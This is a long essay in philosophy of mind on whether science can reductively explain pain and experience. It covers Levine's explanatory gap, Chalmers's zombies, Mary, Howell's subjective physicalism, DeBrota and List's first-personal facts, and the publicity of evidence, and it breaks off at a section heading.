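Levine grants that if pain is the firing of C-fibres, the physical account explains why a person pulls away from a sharp object. But our concept of pain includes how it feels as well as what it does, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres seems to explain why it feels that way rather than some other way. The same argument applies if pain is a functional state instead.

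We can imagine water that isn't H₂O, since a different substance might have behaved like water. But Levine thinks that H₂O could not fail to behave like water while chemistry stayed the same. With pain, we seem able to imagine both pain without C-fibres and C-fibres without pain.

Another objection is that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists can't derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, yet they don't regard falling bodies as a mystery. Levine agrees that some facts may simply be basic, but he thinks a physicalist should expect those facts to be about basic things, and he finds it odd that one should first appear in something as highly organised as a brain.

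Levine allows that pain might be C-fibre firing even though nobody can see why. He holds that what we can conceive of shows only what we know and understand, which may not match the world, so he does not conclude that pain is non-physical.

The argument depends on its first premise, the entailment standard. Woodward would have no reason to accept it, because a doctor can know that blocking a nerve would stop the pain and still imagine the nerve firing painlessly. But Seeger, in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, finds a second version of the argument in Levine's later work. In that version, scientists accept that water is H₂O because the identity explains so much, not because they can deduce it from the meaning of "water". So someone could reject the entailment standard and still think there is a gap, but they would need another way to show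 that C-fibres leave the feeling unexplained.

### The hard problem and zombies

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) distinguishes the problem of explaining experience from what he calls the easy problems, such as explaining how people tell stimuli apart, focus their attention, control their behaviour and report their mental states. The easy problems may take a century or two to solve, but scientists know what a solution would look like. To explain how someone reports a pain, for example, they have to find the mechanism that produces the report.

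The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once proposed that consciousness depends on groups of nerve cells firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second. This might explain how the brain combines information about an object's colour and shape. Chalmers replies that it would not explain why the combined information is experienced.

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), Chalmers turns the hard problem into a short argument:

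1. A physical account of something can explain only its structure and function.
2. Someone who had explained all the structure and function would still not have explained consciousness.
3. Therefore, consciousness has no physical explanation.

Chalmers uses "function" to mean a causal role in producing behaviour. He notes that the argument supports dualism only if we also assume that whatever we can't explain physically is not physical.

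Whether the premises are true depends on the standard of explanation. If explaining pain means finding out what would change it, an account of how remifentanil affects the brain helps to explain why a patient's pain has eased. According to Chalmers, easing pain is more than a change in structure and function, so the first premise looks false by that standard. The premise is much more plausible if an explanation has to entail what it explains.

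Chalmers supports the same conclusion with zombies. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. If the person with the burned hand had a zombie twin, the twin would also wince, run cold water over its hand and say "seven", but nothing would hurt. The argument has four steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible, meaning that there could have been a world that contained them.
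3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not physical.

Chalmers argues that if God could have created a world physically identical to ours but without experience, then experience must be something further that God had to add. He doesn't think that zombies, our physical duplicates in such a world, exist or could exist under our laws of nature.

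Some physicalists reject the first step because they think anyone who fully understood what consciousness is would see a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Others, including Levine, accept the first step but reject the second, for the same reason that Levine does not infer dualism from the gap.

The zombie argument also depends on entailment. If the facts about experience followed logically from the physical facts, a zombie would be as inconceivable as a four-sided triangle. But explanation does not appear in any of the argument's four steps, so persuading Chalmers to adopt a looser standard of explanation would do nothing to refute it.

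### The reply from biology and neuroscience

Mckilliam reports that Taylor (2015), Miracchi (2017), and Klein and Barron (2020) all reply that Levine and Chalmers ask for more than scientists ever provide. Biologists and neuroscientists rarely deduce a phenomenon from physics. They look for factors that make a systematic difference to it, especially ones that help with prediction and control. If that is enough elsewhere, these philosophers see no deep barrier to explaining consciousness in the same way. Wright (2007) adds that it is "scientifically irrelevant" whether a successful theory would remove our sense of mystery.

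Seeger suggests an answer for Levine, who need only claim that scientists could give deductions in principle, not that they actually do. This seems a fair answer in the case of boiling water. A physicalist could reply that everything might be physical even if people could not explain all of it from physics.

Mckilliam thinks the reply from scientific practice is important but sidesteps the metaphysical question. In other sciences, the physical facts seem to entail the facts about larger things, even if nobody writes out the deduction. Experience still seems to be an exception, and philosophers can still ask why. It may involve non-physical properties, or we may only think the entailment fails because of limits on our thinking or peculiarities in our concepts of experience. Or the puzzle may fade as predictions improve, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth expects.

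People who expect the puzzle about experience to fade often compare experience with life or heat. Daniel Dennett imagines someone insisting that biologists had explained reproduction and growth but not life itself. Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that even the vitalists, who thought living things needed a special force, were asking how a merely physical thing could do what living things do. Similarly, physicists can explain why heat expands metal and spreads from one object to another, and they leave out only the sensation of hotness, which is an experience. This weakens the comparison, though it doesn't prove that the puzzle will last.

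Mckilliam's verdict seems right. If a neuroscientist finds out which processes start a pain, which ones stop it and why a drug works on one kind and not another, it would be unreasonable to deny that they have explained something about pain. A methodological instrumentalist could be satisfied with that, but a strict instrumentalist must also claim that there is nothing else to find out, and the way biologists use the word "explain" is no evidence for that claim. Mckilliam thinks researchers should worry more about whether they can measure consciousness well enough to predict and control it.

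### Maxwell's two kinds of explanation

Nicholas Maxwell thinks that physicists can explain so much only because they leave experience out. In *The Mind-Body Problem and Explanatory Dualism* (2000), he imagines a person in a sealed space capsule and a complete theory of physics. Given a full physical description of the capsule at one moment, the theory would predict every later physical state, including the movements of the person's lips, without describing how anything looked or felt to the person. So the fact that the theory leaves out experience is no evidence that experience is unreal or unintelligible.

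Maxwell argues that trying to fill the omission with laws linking brain states to experiences would ruin the theory as an explanation. Very different arrangements of nerve cells might all go with seeing the same red, so even one linking law would be enormously complicated. If there were ten billion kinds of experience, the theory would need ten billion of these laws. The expanded theory might predict every experience correctly, but it would lack the unity that made the original explanatory. On this view, prediction is not enough for an explanation, even when it covers what people feel.

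This argument assumes that no simple pattern relates experiences to brains. Maxwell may be too quick to assume this, since he thinks that experiences depend on the brain's functional organisation, which might be simpler to describe than the behaviour of individual cells. Chalmers hopes that a few basic principles will link brains and experiences, and if he is right, the enlarged theory could still be fairly unified.

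Maxwell's alternative is "personalistic" explanation, in which we understand someone by imagining ourselves in their place. A friend who has also been burned can understand why the person in the kitchen shouted, swore and stayed away from the stove for a week. Maxwell regards this as a legitimate kind of explanation that is irreducible to physics. It makes the unfamiliar familiar, whereas physicists often explain familiar things using unfamiliar ones.

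But the friend's explanation relies on the fact that burns hurt, and doesn't show why a certain kind of brain activity should go with that feeling. Maxwell accepts this, and concludes that there is no real problem because no kind of explanation could solve it. That conclusion is hard to accept, because we can still understand the question even if neither kind of explanation can connect the brain activity with the hurt and we have to live without an answer.

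Maxwell's capsule also raises Kim's worry about causes. If we can predict from physics alone that the person will say "seven", it is unclear what the hurt contributes to the personalistic explanation of why they said it.

### Two real predictors

The pain signature that Wager and colleagues found is a weighted map of brain activity, which a computer turns into a single number. In their first experiment, it correctly picked out at least 94 per cent of cases of painful heat (its sensitivity) and excluded at least 94 per cent of cases in which people felt harmless warmth or expected or remembered pain (its specificity). In another experiment, 40 people looked at photographs of their former partners after a recent break-up. Given two scans of the same person, one taken during painful heat and one during a photograph, the signature picked out the heat 95 per cent of the time.

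These results make the signature a good predictor under laboratory conditions, but it might still be like the barometer. Remifentanil weakened both the signature and the reported pain, as we would expect if the signature tracked a cause of pain. But the drug acts on many parts of the nervous system, so it might have affected the two by separate routes. For Woodward's purposes, researchers would need to change the activity in the signature without changing anything else that affects pain.

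Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, later tested whether placebos lower the signature's response, using combined data on 603 people from 20 brain-imaging studies. Placebos lowered people's pain ratings by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, but lowered the signature's response by less than a tenth of one. The placebos may have reduced pain by changing brain activity that the signature misses, or people may have hurt nearly as much as before and given lower ratings. Either way, the signature alone doesn't explain why the ratings fell.

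The signature shows which brain activity accompanies pain, but not the steps by which a burn leads to a pain rating, so it doesn't give a mechanism either. Even a complete account of those steps would not meet Levine's standard, because someone could still conceive of the steps occurring without pain.

Centaur is a much more general predictor. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a Meta language model on written versions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data had been left out of training better than models that psychologists had designed for the task. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

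Critics object that Centaur predicts choices without explaining them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. The process that produces Centaur's answers evidently lacks the limits of human memory. This counts against Centaur by Woodward's standard as well as the mechanists', because lengthening a list is an intervention, and Centaur wrongly predicts its effect on people.

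A predictor like this can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model predicted badly, since those choices must follow some pattern the simpler model had missed. They used these choices to improve the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur, in a form people could understand. Pain researchers could use the same method to find patterns in ratings that their own models miss. But the method can only find patterns in the data, so it would not reveal a difference in how two pains felt if the people who had them gave the same ratings and behaved the same way.

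## Objective and subjective properties

Other people can check a pain rating, a brain scan or a wince. If the felt pain of a burn is a different kind of thing, scientists might predict every outward sign of pain and still be unable to say what pain is. Philosophers often describe this difference by calling science objective and experience subjective, but they use "subjective" in at least three senses, and the contrast threatens reduction in only some of them.

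### Three meanings of "subjective"

In everyday speech, a subjective claim is a matter of opinion. Searle's *Consciousness* (2000) illustrates this with two claims about Bill Clinton. People don't need to rely on their own attitudes to settle whether Clinton weighs 210 pounds, but they do to judge whether he is a good president.

Searle separates this from how things exist. Mountains and molecules would exist even if nothing were conscious, whereas pains and itches exist only while someone feels them. So whether the burned hand hurts is not a matter of opinion, even though the pain exists only for the person who has it. Searle thinks people confuse the two meanings when they argue that science is objective, consciousness is subjective, and so there can be no science of consciousness. Scientific claims have to be independent of the researcher's attitudes, and neurology textbooks already make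 such claims about the causes and treatment of pain.

Something that exists only for one person is also private to that person. Clark (2019) points out in *Locating Consciousness* that if pain were public, we would already know whether fish suffer when hooked.

"Subjective" can also mean that people have to experience something in order to understand it. In *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, Howell (2009) says that an objective theory cannot require anyone to enter, or even be able to enter, a state of an exact type in order to understand states of that type fully. By this standard, a theory of burn pain is not objective if it requires people to feel that pain in order to understand the pain fully.

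The details of the condition deal with two awkward cases. People have to be awake to understand a theory of wakefulness, but not to any exact degree, so the theory can still be objective. David Hume described someone who has seen every shade of blue but one and can imagine the missing shade. That person understands the shade without having seen it, but only because they can produce the experience themselves.

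Howell applies the terms "objective" and "subjective" to theories and points of view, but we can extend them to properties. A property is *objective* if a person can fully understand it without being in the state that has it, and *subjective* if a person can fully understand it only by being in that state.

A state can be private without having any subjective properties in this sense. If someone silently counts to ten, nobody else can observe the counting, but anyone can understand what the person is doing. A friend who once burned a hand may understand very well how a burn hurts without having any access to another person's pain.

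DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, use a different definition, on which something is objective if it stays the same when the point of view changes. Whether the kettle is to the left of the stove depends on where someone is standing, but the distance between the kettle and the stove does not. By this definition, it is an objective fact that the person with the burned hand is in pain at noon, because it is true from every point of view. Yet someone who had never felt pain could know this fact without knowing what pain is like. So a fact can be objective in DeBrota and List's sense even if it involves a property that is subjective in the sense adapted from Howell.

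### The argument against reduction

If "subjective" means that people have to experience something to understand it fully, the main argument against reducing experience is:

1. Science describes only objective properties.
2. Experiences have subjective properties, such as the hurtfulness of a pain.
3. To reduce a property is to describe it completely in the terms of the reducing science.
4. Therefore, science cannot reduce the subjective properties of experience.

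Even if the argument is sound, scientists could still predict reports and other public signs, because these are objective. A methodological instrumentalist could therefore use the argument as a reason to stop looking for a reduction. A strict instrumentalist could not, because the second premise implies that there is more to understand about pain than its usefulness in making predictions.

### The bat, Mary and the feeling of pain

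Thomas Nagel famously defended the second premise in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. A zoologist could learn exactly how this works, and could also imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects by mouth at night. But Nagel says imagining this would show only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, and he wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

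Nagel contrasted this with lightning. A Martian who couldn't see could still learn what lightning is, and scientists understand it better by relying less on how it looks to human eyes. But if they move away from the bat's point of view, they seem to get further from the experience they wanted to understand. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, not that it was false.

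The bat example might show only that our imagination and our knowledge of bats are limited. Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, published in 1982, avoids part of this problem by supposing that the science is complete. Mary is a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. She has learned, through black-and-white screens, everything that physics, biology and neuroscience can teach about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red.

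Jackson originally concluded that physicalism was false. Howell thinks Jackson should have concluded only that objective theories can't teach people everything. Howell quotes a parody in which Paul Churchland supposes that dualism is true and that Mary has also learned everything about "ectoplasm", a non-physical substance responsible for experience. She would still learn something when she saw the rose. Howell concludes that Mary's list of what exists is inadequate because it is a list, and adding non-physical items to it would not help.

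Some physicalists say Mary has merely become connected to colours in a way she had previously only read about. Howell replies that this can't be the whole explanation, because someone might read about what a salt pill does to their blood, then take one and learn nothing. Anyone who says seeing red is different has to explain why, and Howell thinks any good explanation will admit that Mary had to have the experience to learn what she did.

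Saul Kripke and Searle offer a more direct argument against reducing pain. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to make molecules move. God has to do something more to make people feel warmth, but the heat exists even if nobody feels it. But if God made C-fibres fire and nobody felt pain, there would be no pain.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that reductions like that of heat set aside how things appear to people. Physicists separated molecular motion from the warmth that people feel, used the word "heat" for the motion, and treated the felt warmth as an effect on observers. Doing the same with pain would set aside the hurt, which is both the pain itself and what the reduction was supposed to help us understand.

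Searle thinks this shows something about how people define things and has no deep consequences for what exists. The abstract of *A Rediscovery of Consciousness* (1994) describes the resulting position that consciousness is a physical feature of certain brain states but is not identical to any of their objective features.

This argument explains why the reduction of heat is a poor guide to the reduction of pain. But it rules out only reductions that leave out how pain feels, and an identity theorist can say that the feeling itself is brain activity.

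### Can science describe subjective properties?

Some researchers reject the first premise. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, say that a scientific explanation has to be objective but can be about something subjective. They trace the opposite assumption to Galileo, who left the way things feel out of science. They also criticize researchers who study only what people can report for putting the report before the experience, since people can report their experiences only because they have them.

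Ellia and colleagues' main example is the experience of space. Someone stares at the middle of a large, dark screen and reports "a vast, empty canvas". Five dashed ovals then flash up in different places. The person can still point to where each one was, but does not have time to report all ten distances between them. Ellia and colleagues argue that the person must have experienced the ovals as various distances apart, since otherwise they would not have appeared to be where they were. Explaining the reports would show how attention and memory work, but not why the screen looks spread out.

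To explain that, Ellia and colleagues first describe the experience. They think that experienced space is made up of countless patches, or "spots", related in four ways:

- Every spot overlaps itself.
- Every spot partly overlaps some other spots.
- Connected spots join to form larger spots.
- Every spot includes other spots and lies within others.

They then look for a physical structure with matching relations. They use integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a certain structure of causes and effects. They argue that a grid of neurons connected to their neighbours has a matching structure and that a randomly connected network does not. They predict that if people lost these connections, their experienced space would shrink without their noticing. They also cite stroke patients who lose half of their experienced space and may not realise that anything is wrong.

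This is a good answer to people who think scientists can't study anything private. But someone who had never seen anything could learn all four relations from a textbook, so they are objective in the sense that matters to the argument. The theory may explain how visual space is organised, but it is less clear that it could teach someone what seeing is like. Pain looks even harder to explain, because a burn's location and size might match some structure in the brain, but its hurtfulness has no obvious parts. Ellia and colleagues insist that there must be a reason why each experience feels as it does. They could be right, but their account of space doesn't show that an objective theory could capture all of that feeling.

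Searle also thinks science can study subjective things, though he doesn't think it can reduce them. In a review of Searle's book, Dennett (1993) writes that on this view science accommodates subjective existence "alongside (not within)" its objective account. A doctor who says that heat made the hand hurt has described something about the hurt. So the first premise would be more plausible if it were that science can *completely* describe only objective properties. The argument would still work, and it would be compatible with everything in Searle's neurology textbooks.

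### Is pain an objective state of the brain?

Other physicalists deny the second premise. They think pain is a brain state, or a state with a certain causal role, and that people can understand such states completely without being in them.

U. T. Place defended the identity theory partly by explaining why it seems absurd. He thought that people commit a "phenomenological fallacy". Someone who reports seeing a green after-image may mean only that they are having the kind of experience they normally have when they look at something green. People commit the fallacy when they take the report to describe a green thing and conclude that, since nothing in the brain is green, the thing must be non-physical. Tartaglia (2013) revives Place's explanation and suggests that there are advantages to defining our concepts of conscious states by what those states do.

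Place's reply shows that we don't need to look for a green object in the head, but it is less helpful with pain. If someone says only that this is the kind of experience they normally have when they touch something hot, they have identified the pain by its cause without saying what it is like.

Physicalists who deny the second premise also have to account for Mary's case. Papineau explains that older physicalists took every concept of a conscious state to be a concept of a causal role. On that view, Mary could have had all those concepts in her room. David Lewis suggested that she gains only abilities, such as the ability to imagine and recognise red. This may be part of what happens to her, but someone with a burned hand seems to know what the pain is like while they have it, even if they are bad at imagining it afterwards.

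Jackson later became a physicalist. In *Physicalism and the A Priori*, he argues that if facts about experience are physical, it must be possible in principle to work them out from the physical facts. He therefore has to deny that Mary discovers any fact she could not have worked out in her room. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that someone born unable to feel pain could work out from a textbook what a burn feels like.

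Clark objects to identity theorists because he thinks experiences are private. According to Clark, Patricia Churchland holds that experiences just are brain states. Brain states are public, so experiences would have to be public too. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Consciousness and the Representational Relation*, he imagines future scientists pointing at something in a brain and saying, "That just is your pain." The obvious reply, he writes, is that it is essential to pain that someone feels it.

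This objection is too quick, because an identity theorist can say that the scientists observe the pain without feeling it, just as a doctor can measure a fever without having one. But this reply only explains why pain is private. If the patient learns something by feeling the pain that no scientist could learn by observing it, then pain has a subjective property. An identity theorist who admits this has accepted the second premise and needs to reject the third.

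### Wholly physical but not fully described

Howell rejects the third premise. He thinks that everything is physical and that experiences have subjective properties, in the sense that no one can fully understand an experience without having it. He defines physicalism as, roughly, the view that the basic, non-mental features of the world settle everything else. This definition doesn't depend on what anyone could learn from a theory, so it is compatible with Mary learning something from the rose.

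On Howell's preferred version of the view, physics could describe every property in the world, but not completely. It would leave out some *aspects* of properties, which Howell compares to the halves of an atom. The ancient atomists believed that atoms had no smaller parts, yet an atom that takes up space has a front half and a back half. The atomists answered that we can distinguish the halves in thought, although nothing could separate them. Howell thinks that the hurt of pain is related to a brain state in much the same way. Someone in the state can attend to the hurt, but neither could exist without the other. If a list of everything physical already includes the brain state, adding the hurt would be redundant.

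This gives Howell an answer to Kim's worry that pains cause nothing. The worry arises because it seems the brain activity could have had the same effects without the hurt. If Howell is right, nobody could remove the hurt without also removing the brain activity.

An older objection, which J. J. C. Smart took from Max Black, is that identifying two properties never eliminates one of them. Astronomers discovered that the Morning Star and the Evening Star are the same planet, which people had recognised by two different properties. If pain and C-fibre firing are the same property, people must apparently recognise it by two further properties, one of which is the way it hurts.

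Howell replies that this assumes there must be two properties whenever we have two ways of thinking about something and cannot tell by reasoning alone that they concern the same thing. He thinks the number of properties does not depend on how we think about them. For the same reason, he treats our ability to conceive of zombies as only a fallible guide to whether they are possible.

Critics could still insist that an aspect is just a property under another name, and Howell allows for this. Physics would then leave out some properties, but he thinks those properties could still be physical, because the basic non-mental features of the world would determine them.

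Howell's objection to the third premise seems right. If ontological reduction means showing that pain is nothing over and above brain activity, it doesn't require a complete description of what pain is like. But someone still has to show that the reduction holds, and Howell's case for it rests mainly on the advantages of a unified picture of the world in which experiences have effects, rather than on neuroscientific findings about pain.

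Howell also admits he can't explain why certain physical states have these aspects. He suggests this might be no more mysterious than our inability to analyse a poem using only mathematics. But we can say much more about why mathematics leaves out what a poem means than about why C-fibre firing hurts.

### Two concepts of one property

According to Papineau, most contemporary physicalists accept the first steps of Jackson's and Kripke's arguments. They usually deny the third premise by appealing to *phenomenal concepts*, which people use to think about their experiences from the inside. On this view, Mary gains a new concept of a property she already knew about. Some philosophers compare phenomenal concepts to quotation marks, which let a writer refer to a word by including the word itself. Someone with a burned hand might similarly think about the pain by including the pain itself in the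 thought.

A scientific concept and a phenomenal concept could then refer to the same state, even though nobody could discover this by reflecting on the concepts. Jessica Taylor's *Does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life* illustrates this with handedness. In 1957, physicists showed that the laws of our universe distinguish left from right. Taylor imagines a universe like ours except that its laws don't. If everything in it were replaced by its mirror image, no experiment could detect the change, and its physicists conclude that there would be no physical difference. Yet a normal clock and a backwards clock still look different to the people who live there.

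Some philosophers in that universe infer that physics has left something out. Others divide concepts into those that survive mirror reversal, such as the concepts of algebra, and those that don't, such as the concepts people use when they draw a left hand. They agree that nobody could define the second kind using the first, but they think both could refer to the same physical things. They cite evidence that someone's neurons fire in one pattern when they look at a normal clock and in another, which is not merely the mirror image of the first, when they look at a backwards clock. So seeing a normal clock may be the same thing as having the first pattern.

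Their critics reply that people understand left and right too well for this to be true. If someone can picture a left hand perfectly clearly, it would be strange if they didn't know what they were thinking about. The illusionists in Taylor's story, who deny that anything has absolute handedness, are more instrumentalist and are satisfied with predicting what people report about clocks.

Taylor thinks that mirror-image people in such a universe would have the same experiences as the originals, and that colour experiences are reasonably similar to experiences of handedness. She is less sure about consciousness in general.

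The analogy shows that a difference between concepts need not involve a further property, but it may not show what Mary was missing. Someone in that universe with only a radio could not explain to a distant stranger which hand they call the left. The stranger could not tell which hand the word refers to, but could still know what it is like to have two hands. Howell argues that Mary's ignorance is different. While still in her room, she can know that she will see a rose at three o'clock, and she can point to a scan of someone else's brain and think, "I will have an experience like that," but she still doesn't know what it will be like.

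Howell also thinks phenomenal concepts can't explain experience, because having an experience doesn't depend on having a concept of it. A burn hurts whether or not anyone has formed a concept of the hurt. If having the concept were part of what makes it hurt, the concept would be subjective too, and no objective theory could fully explain it. This seems a good objection to using phenomenal concepts to explain why there is experience at all. Physicalists can still use them to explain why an identity might be true even though it doesn't seem true.

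### Keeping experience out of the objective world

Clark accepts that science can't reduce experience and tries to explain why. He argues that we know the world only by representing it, and that we shouldn't expect to find the terms of a representation among the things it represents. We can count the cats in a room, for example, without finding any numbers there. Clark thinks that colours, tastes and pains are the terms in which each person's mind represents the world. If so, we shouldn't expect to find the hurt of a pain in a brain scan.

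Clark uses an example of Dennett's to support this. After looking at a picture of an American flag with green and white stripes, people see a red stripe that isn't there. Nobody will find a red stripe in the room or the brain, but he thinks the red is still a real part of the experience.

Clark would ordinarily say that he eats chocolate because he likes the taste, while a scientist would explain the same behaviour by what happens in his brain. Clark considers both explanations valid and predictive, but he doesn't think the taste and the brain activity act on each other. He concludes that physical scientists can go on improving their predictions without worrying about how to reduce experience.

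For working scientists, this comes close to methodological instrumentalism. But Clark still hopes for an explanation of why only certain systems have experiences, and he sees promise in an idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A brain can't keep representing its own representations forever, so it has to treat some of them as simple. That might explain why people can't break down red or pain into anything more basic.

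The comparison with numbers makes it less surprising that nobody finds the hurt in a scan. But two people can think about the same number and check each other's sums, whereas they can't share a pain. Metzinger's idea also seems better at explaining why people can't analyse the hurt they feel than why they feel it at all.

### Giving up the idea of one objective world

DeBrota and List think the difficulty may lie in an assumption that physicalists and most dualists share, that there is a single objective world for science to describe. They examine five claims:

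- *First-personal realism.* For every conscious subject, there are facts that hold from that subject's own point of view, such as "I am in pain".
- *Non-solipsism.* There is more than one conscious subject.
- *One world.* Reality consists of a single world.
- *Non-fragmentation.* All the facts in a world are consistent with one another.
- *Non-relationalism.* Facts hold outright, rather than only relative to something.

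They call the last three claims together "objectivism", and argue that all five can't be true. Suppose that the person with the burned hand is in pain and the doctor is not. Then "I am in pain" is a fact from the patient's point of view, and "I am not in pain" is a fact from the doctor's. If both are facts outright, and both belong to one world, that world is inconsistent. We could avoid the conflict by saying instead that the patient is in pain and the doctor is not, but those facts are the same for everyone, so they are no longer first-personal.

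Most philosophers and scientists would give up first-personal realism and say that "I am in pain" is only the patient's way of stating a fact that anyone could state by using the patient's name. A solipsist would instead say that there is only one conscious subject, a view that DeBrota and List consider consistent but unattractive. Anyone who rejects both views has three other options.

*Relationalists* say that "I am in pain" is true relative to the patient and false relative to the doctor. This keeps a single, consistent world. But a complete list of these relative facts would be the same for everyone and would not settle which person on it is me. DeBrota and List therefore doubt that relationalists have kept first-personal facts.

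*Fragmentalists* say that there is one world, but that its facts are not all consistent. The patient's facts are consistent with one another, and so are the doctor's, but the combined facts are not. The philosopher Kit Fine prefers this view to relationalism, although he does not endorse first-personal realism itself. The disadvantage is that logic and probability theory, as normally used, rely on worlds being consistent.

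The last option is that there are *many subjective worlds*, one for each conscious subject. Each world is consistent and contains facts that hold outright. DeBrota and List compare this to replacing a single book about the world with a library with one book for each subject. We could still speak of an objective world, but it would be an abstraction from what stays the same across the subjective ones. List has defended this option elsewhere, though it has the obvious drawback of multiplying worlds.

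DeBrota and List admit that these changes might seem too drastic if consciousness were the only reason to make them. They think quantum mechanics gives another reason. Treating different observers' measurement results as real facts also conflicts with objectivism, under certain assumptions. They don't claim that either puzzle solves the other. The parallel gives only limited support, because some physicists would rather reject one of those assumptions, such as that distant measurements don't influence each other.

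There is also reason to doubt that the bat and Mary examples reveal first-personal facts. A patient with amnesia could know exactly what pain is like without knowing which name on the ward list is theirs, while Mary knows which person she is but doesn't know what red is like. DeBrota and List's argument is mainly about *whose* experience it is, while the argument against reduction is about *what the experience is like*. Someone could therefore accept that science can't fully describe how a burn feels and still believe in one objective world.

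None of these views supports strict instrumentalism, because all of them allow that there is a fact about whether the hand hurts. They differ over whether ontological reduction of the pain is a reasonable aim.

| View | What it implies about the hurt of a burn | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalists who deny the second premise, including the later Jackson | It is physical, and people can fully understand it without feeling it | Reduction |
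| Ellia and colleagues | It is subjective, but an objective theory can explain it by its structure | Reduction |
| Searle | It is a physical feature of the brain that exists only when someone feels it | Neither: scientists can study its causes without reducing it |
| Howell | It is physical, but people can fully understand it only by feeling it | Reduction, but without a complete objective description |
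| Phenomenal-concept strategy | It is physical, and people have two very different concepts of it | Reduction, by identifying it with a physical state |
| Clark | It is real for the person, but is not an item in the objective world | Methodological instrumentalism in practice, with hope of an explanation |
| DeBrota and List | It may involve facts that hold only from one person's point of view | Neither: a revised picture of reality |

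## What others can know of a private experience

When someone burns a hand, only that person feels the pain, whether or not the pain is a physical state. Some scientists and philosophers conclude that experience is not a subject for science. Others think scientists can study it through people's reports of it, but they disagree about what the reports are evidence for.

### The publicity argument

The argument for keeping experience out of science goes roughly as follows:

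1. Something is scientific evidence only if any suitably placed observer could check it.
2. Only the person in pain can observe the pain.
3. Therefore, the pain is not scientific evidence.
4. Scientists can study only what they have evidence about.
5. Therefore, scientists cannot study the pain.

Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, call "consciousness science" an oxymoron. Consciousness is distinctive because of what it is like for the person who has it, and scientists have to keep that out of their data.

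Love gave a fuller version in 2026. Aliens with no past contact with Earth could work out and test our scientific theories, because nothing in those theories depends on who is looking. But an experience is how things appear to one subject, and Love holds that no method could derive that appearance from a description anyone can check. Some physicists think even physical states exist only relative to other systems. Love replies that physics still has general laws relating one system's perspective to another's, while nobody has a law for deriving a feeling from a description of a brain.

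Love also proposes testing claims about consciousness by replacing the word with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether the result is absurd. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's title "Consciousness as Integrated Information" becomes "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information", which sounds absurd. But the test would also rule out research that Love accepts on how experience breaks down under anaesthesia, since the claim that an anaesthetist can switch off consciousness becomes absurd after the same substitution.

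The weak point of the argument is its last step, because there may be evidence about a pain even if the pain is not itself evidence. Nobody can observe the Earth's core, but geologists learn about it from earthquake waves. Love could answer that geologists know independently how waves travel through iron, whereas nobody has ever checked another person's report of pain against the pain itself. So the argument depends on whether a report can be good evidence of something that only the reporter can observe.

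Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, starts from the fact that psychologists regularly rely on people's introspective reports, a practice that is hard to reconcile with the rule that evidence must be public. He rejects that rule and also a weaker one, under which a private method is acceptable if other people can publicly confirm that it is reliable.

Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, warns that dropping the rule that methods must be public would open science to people who claim to see auras. They tell others to stare at the middle of someone's forehead for at least 30 seconds and wait for a coloured halo. Most people who try this see nothing. Piccinini therefore keeps the rule and counts a method as public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they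 do. An observation made by a lone astronomer qualifies because anyone else at the telescope would have seen the same thing.

Piccinini thinks reports of experience can also be public evidence, because the scientist observes the report and uses it as data. In descriptive experience sampling, a person carries a beeper that goes off at random and writes down what they were experiencing just before each beep. The next day, an investigator asks them for more detail and tries to correct mistakes. Although only one person had the experiences, Piccinini thinks any investigator can use the method to collect descriptions of them.

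By this standard, a pain rating is public, since two doctors who hear a patient say 7 will both write down 7. They can also test whether the patient is answering carelessly. If the ratings rise with the temperature of a hot plate, fall after an opioid and are about the same when the plate returns to an earlier setting, the patient is probably not guessing. Piccinini adds that outsiders who combine a person's reports with other evidence may end up with a more accurate view of that person's mind than the person has. This is plausible for someone's motives, but much less so for whether their hand hurts now.

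None of these checks tests the assumption that people who say they hurt more usually do hurt more. If everyone's ratings followed the hot plate's temperature but their feelings did not, the doctors would get the same results. Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, replies that other sciences rely on untestable assumptions too. Physicists must assume that there is an external world and that their senses reflect it. They can at least compare what several people see, but this comparison helps only if they already trust the senses in general.

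Chalmers's reply seems to defeat the publicity argument. Love's own remarks on pain also support the reply. They call self-report "the gold standard" for measuring pain, which it could hardly be if it were no evidence of pain.

*Respecting Privacy* concedes that pains are real but excludes them from scientific explanations of behaviour. When someone touches a live wire, researchers could in principle trace observable events from the skin to the moan, so they would never need to mention an unobservable pain. This is Kim's worry about causes again, and privacy adds little to it, because if the physical events left the pain no causal role, it would still have none if everyone could observe it.

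### The beetle in the box

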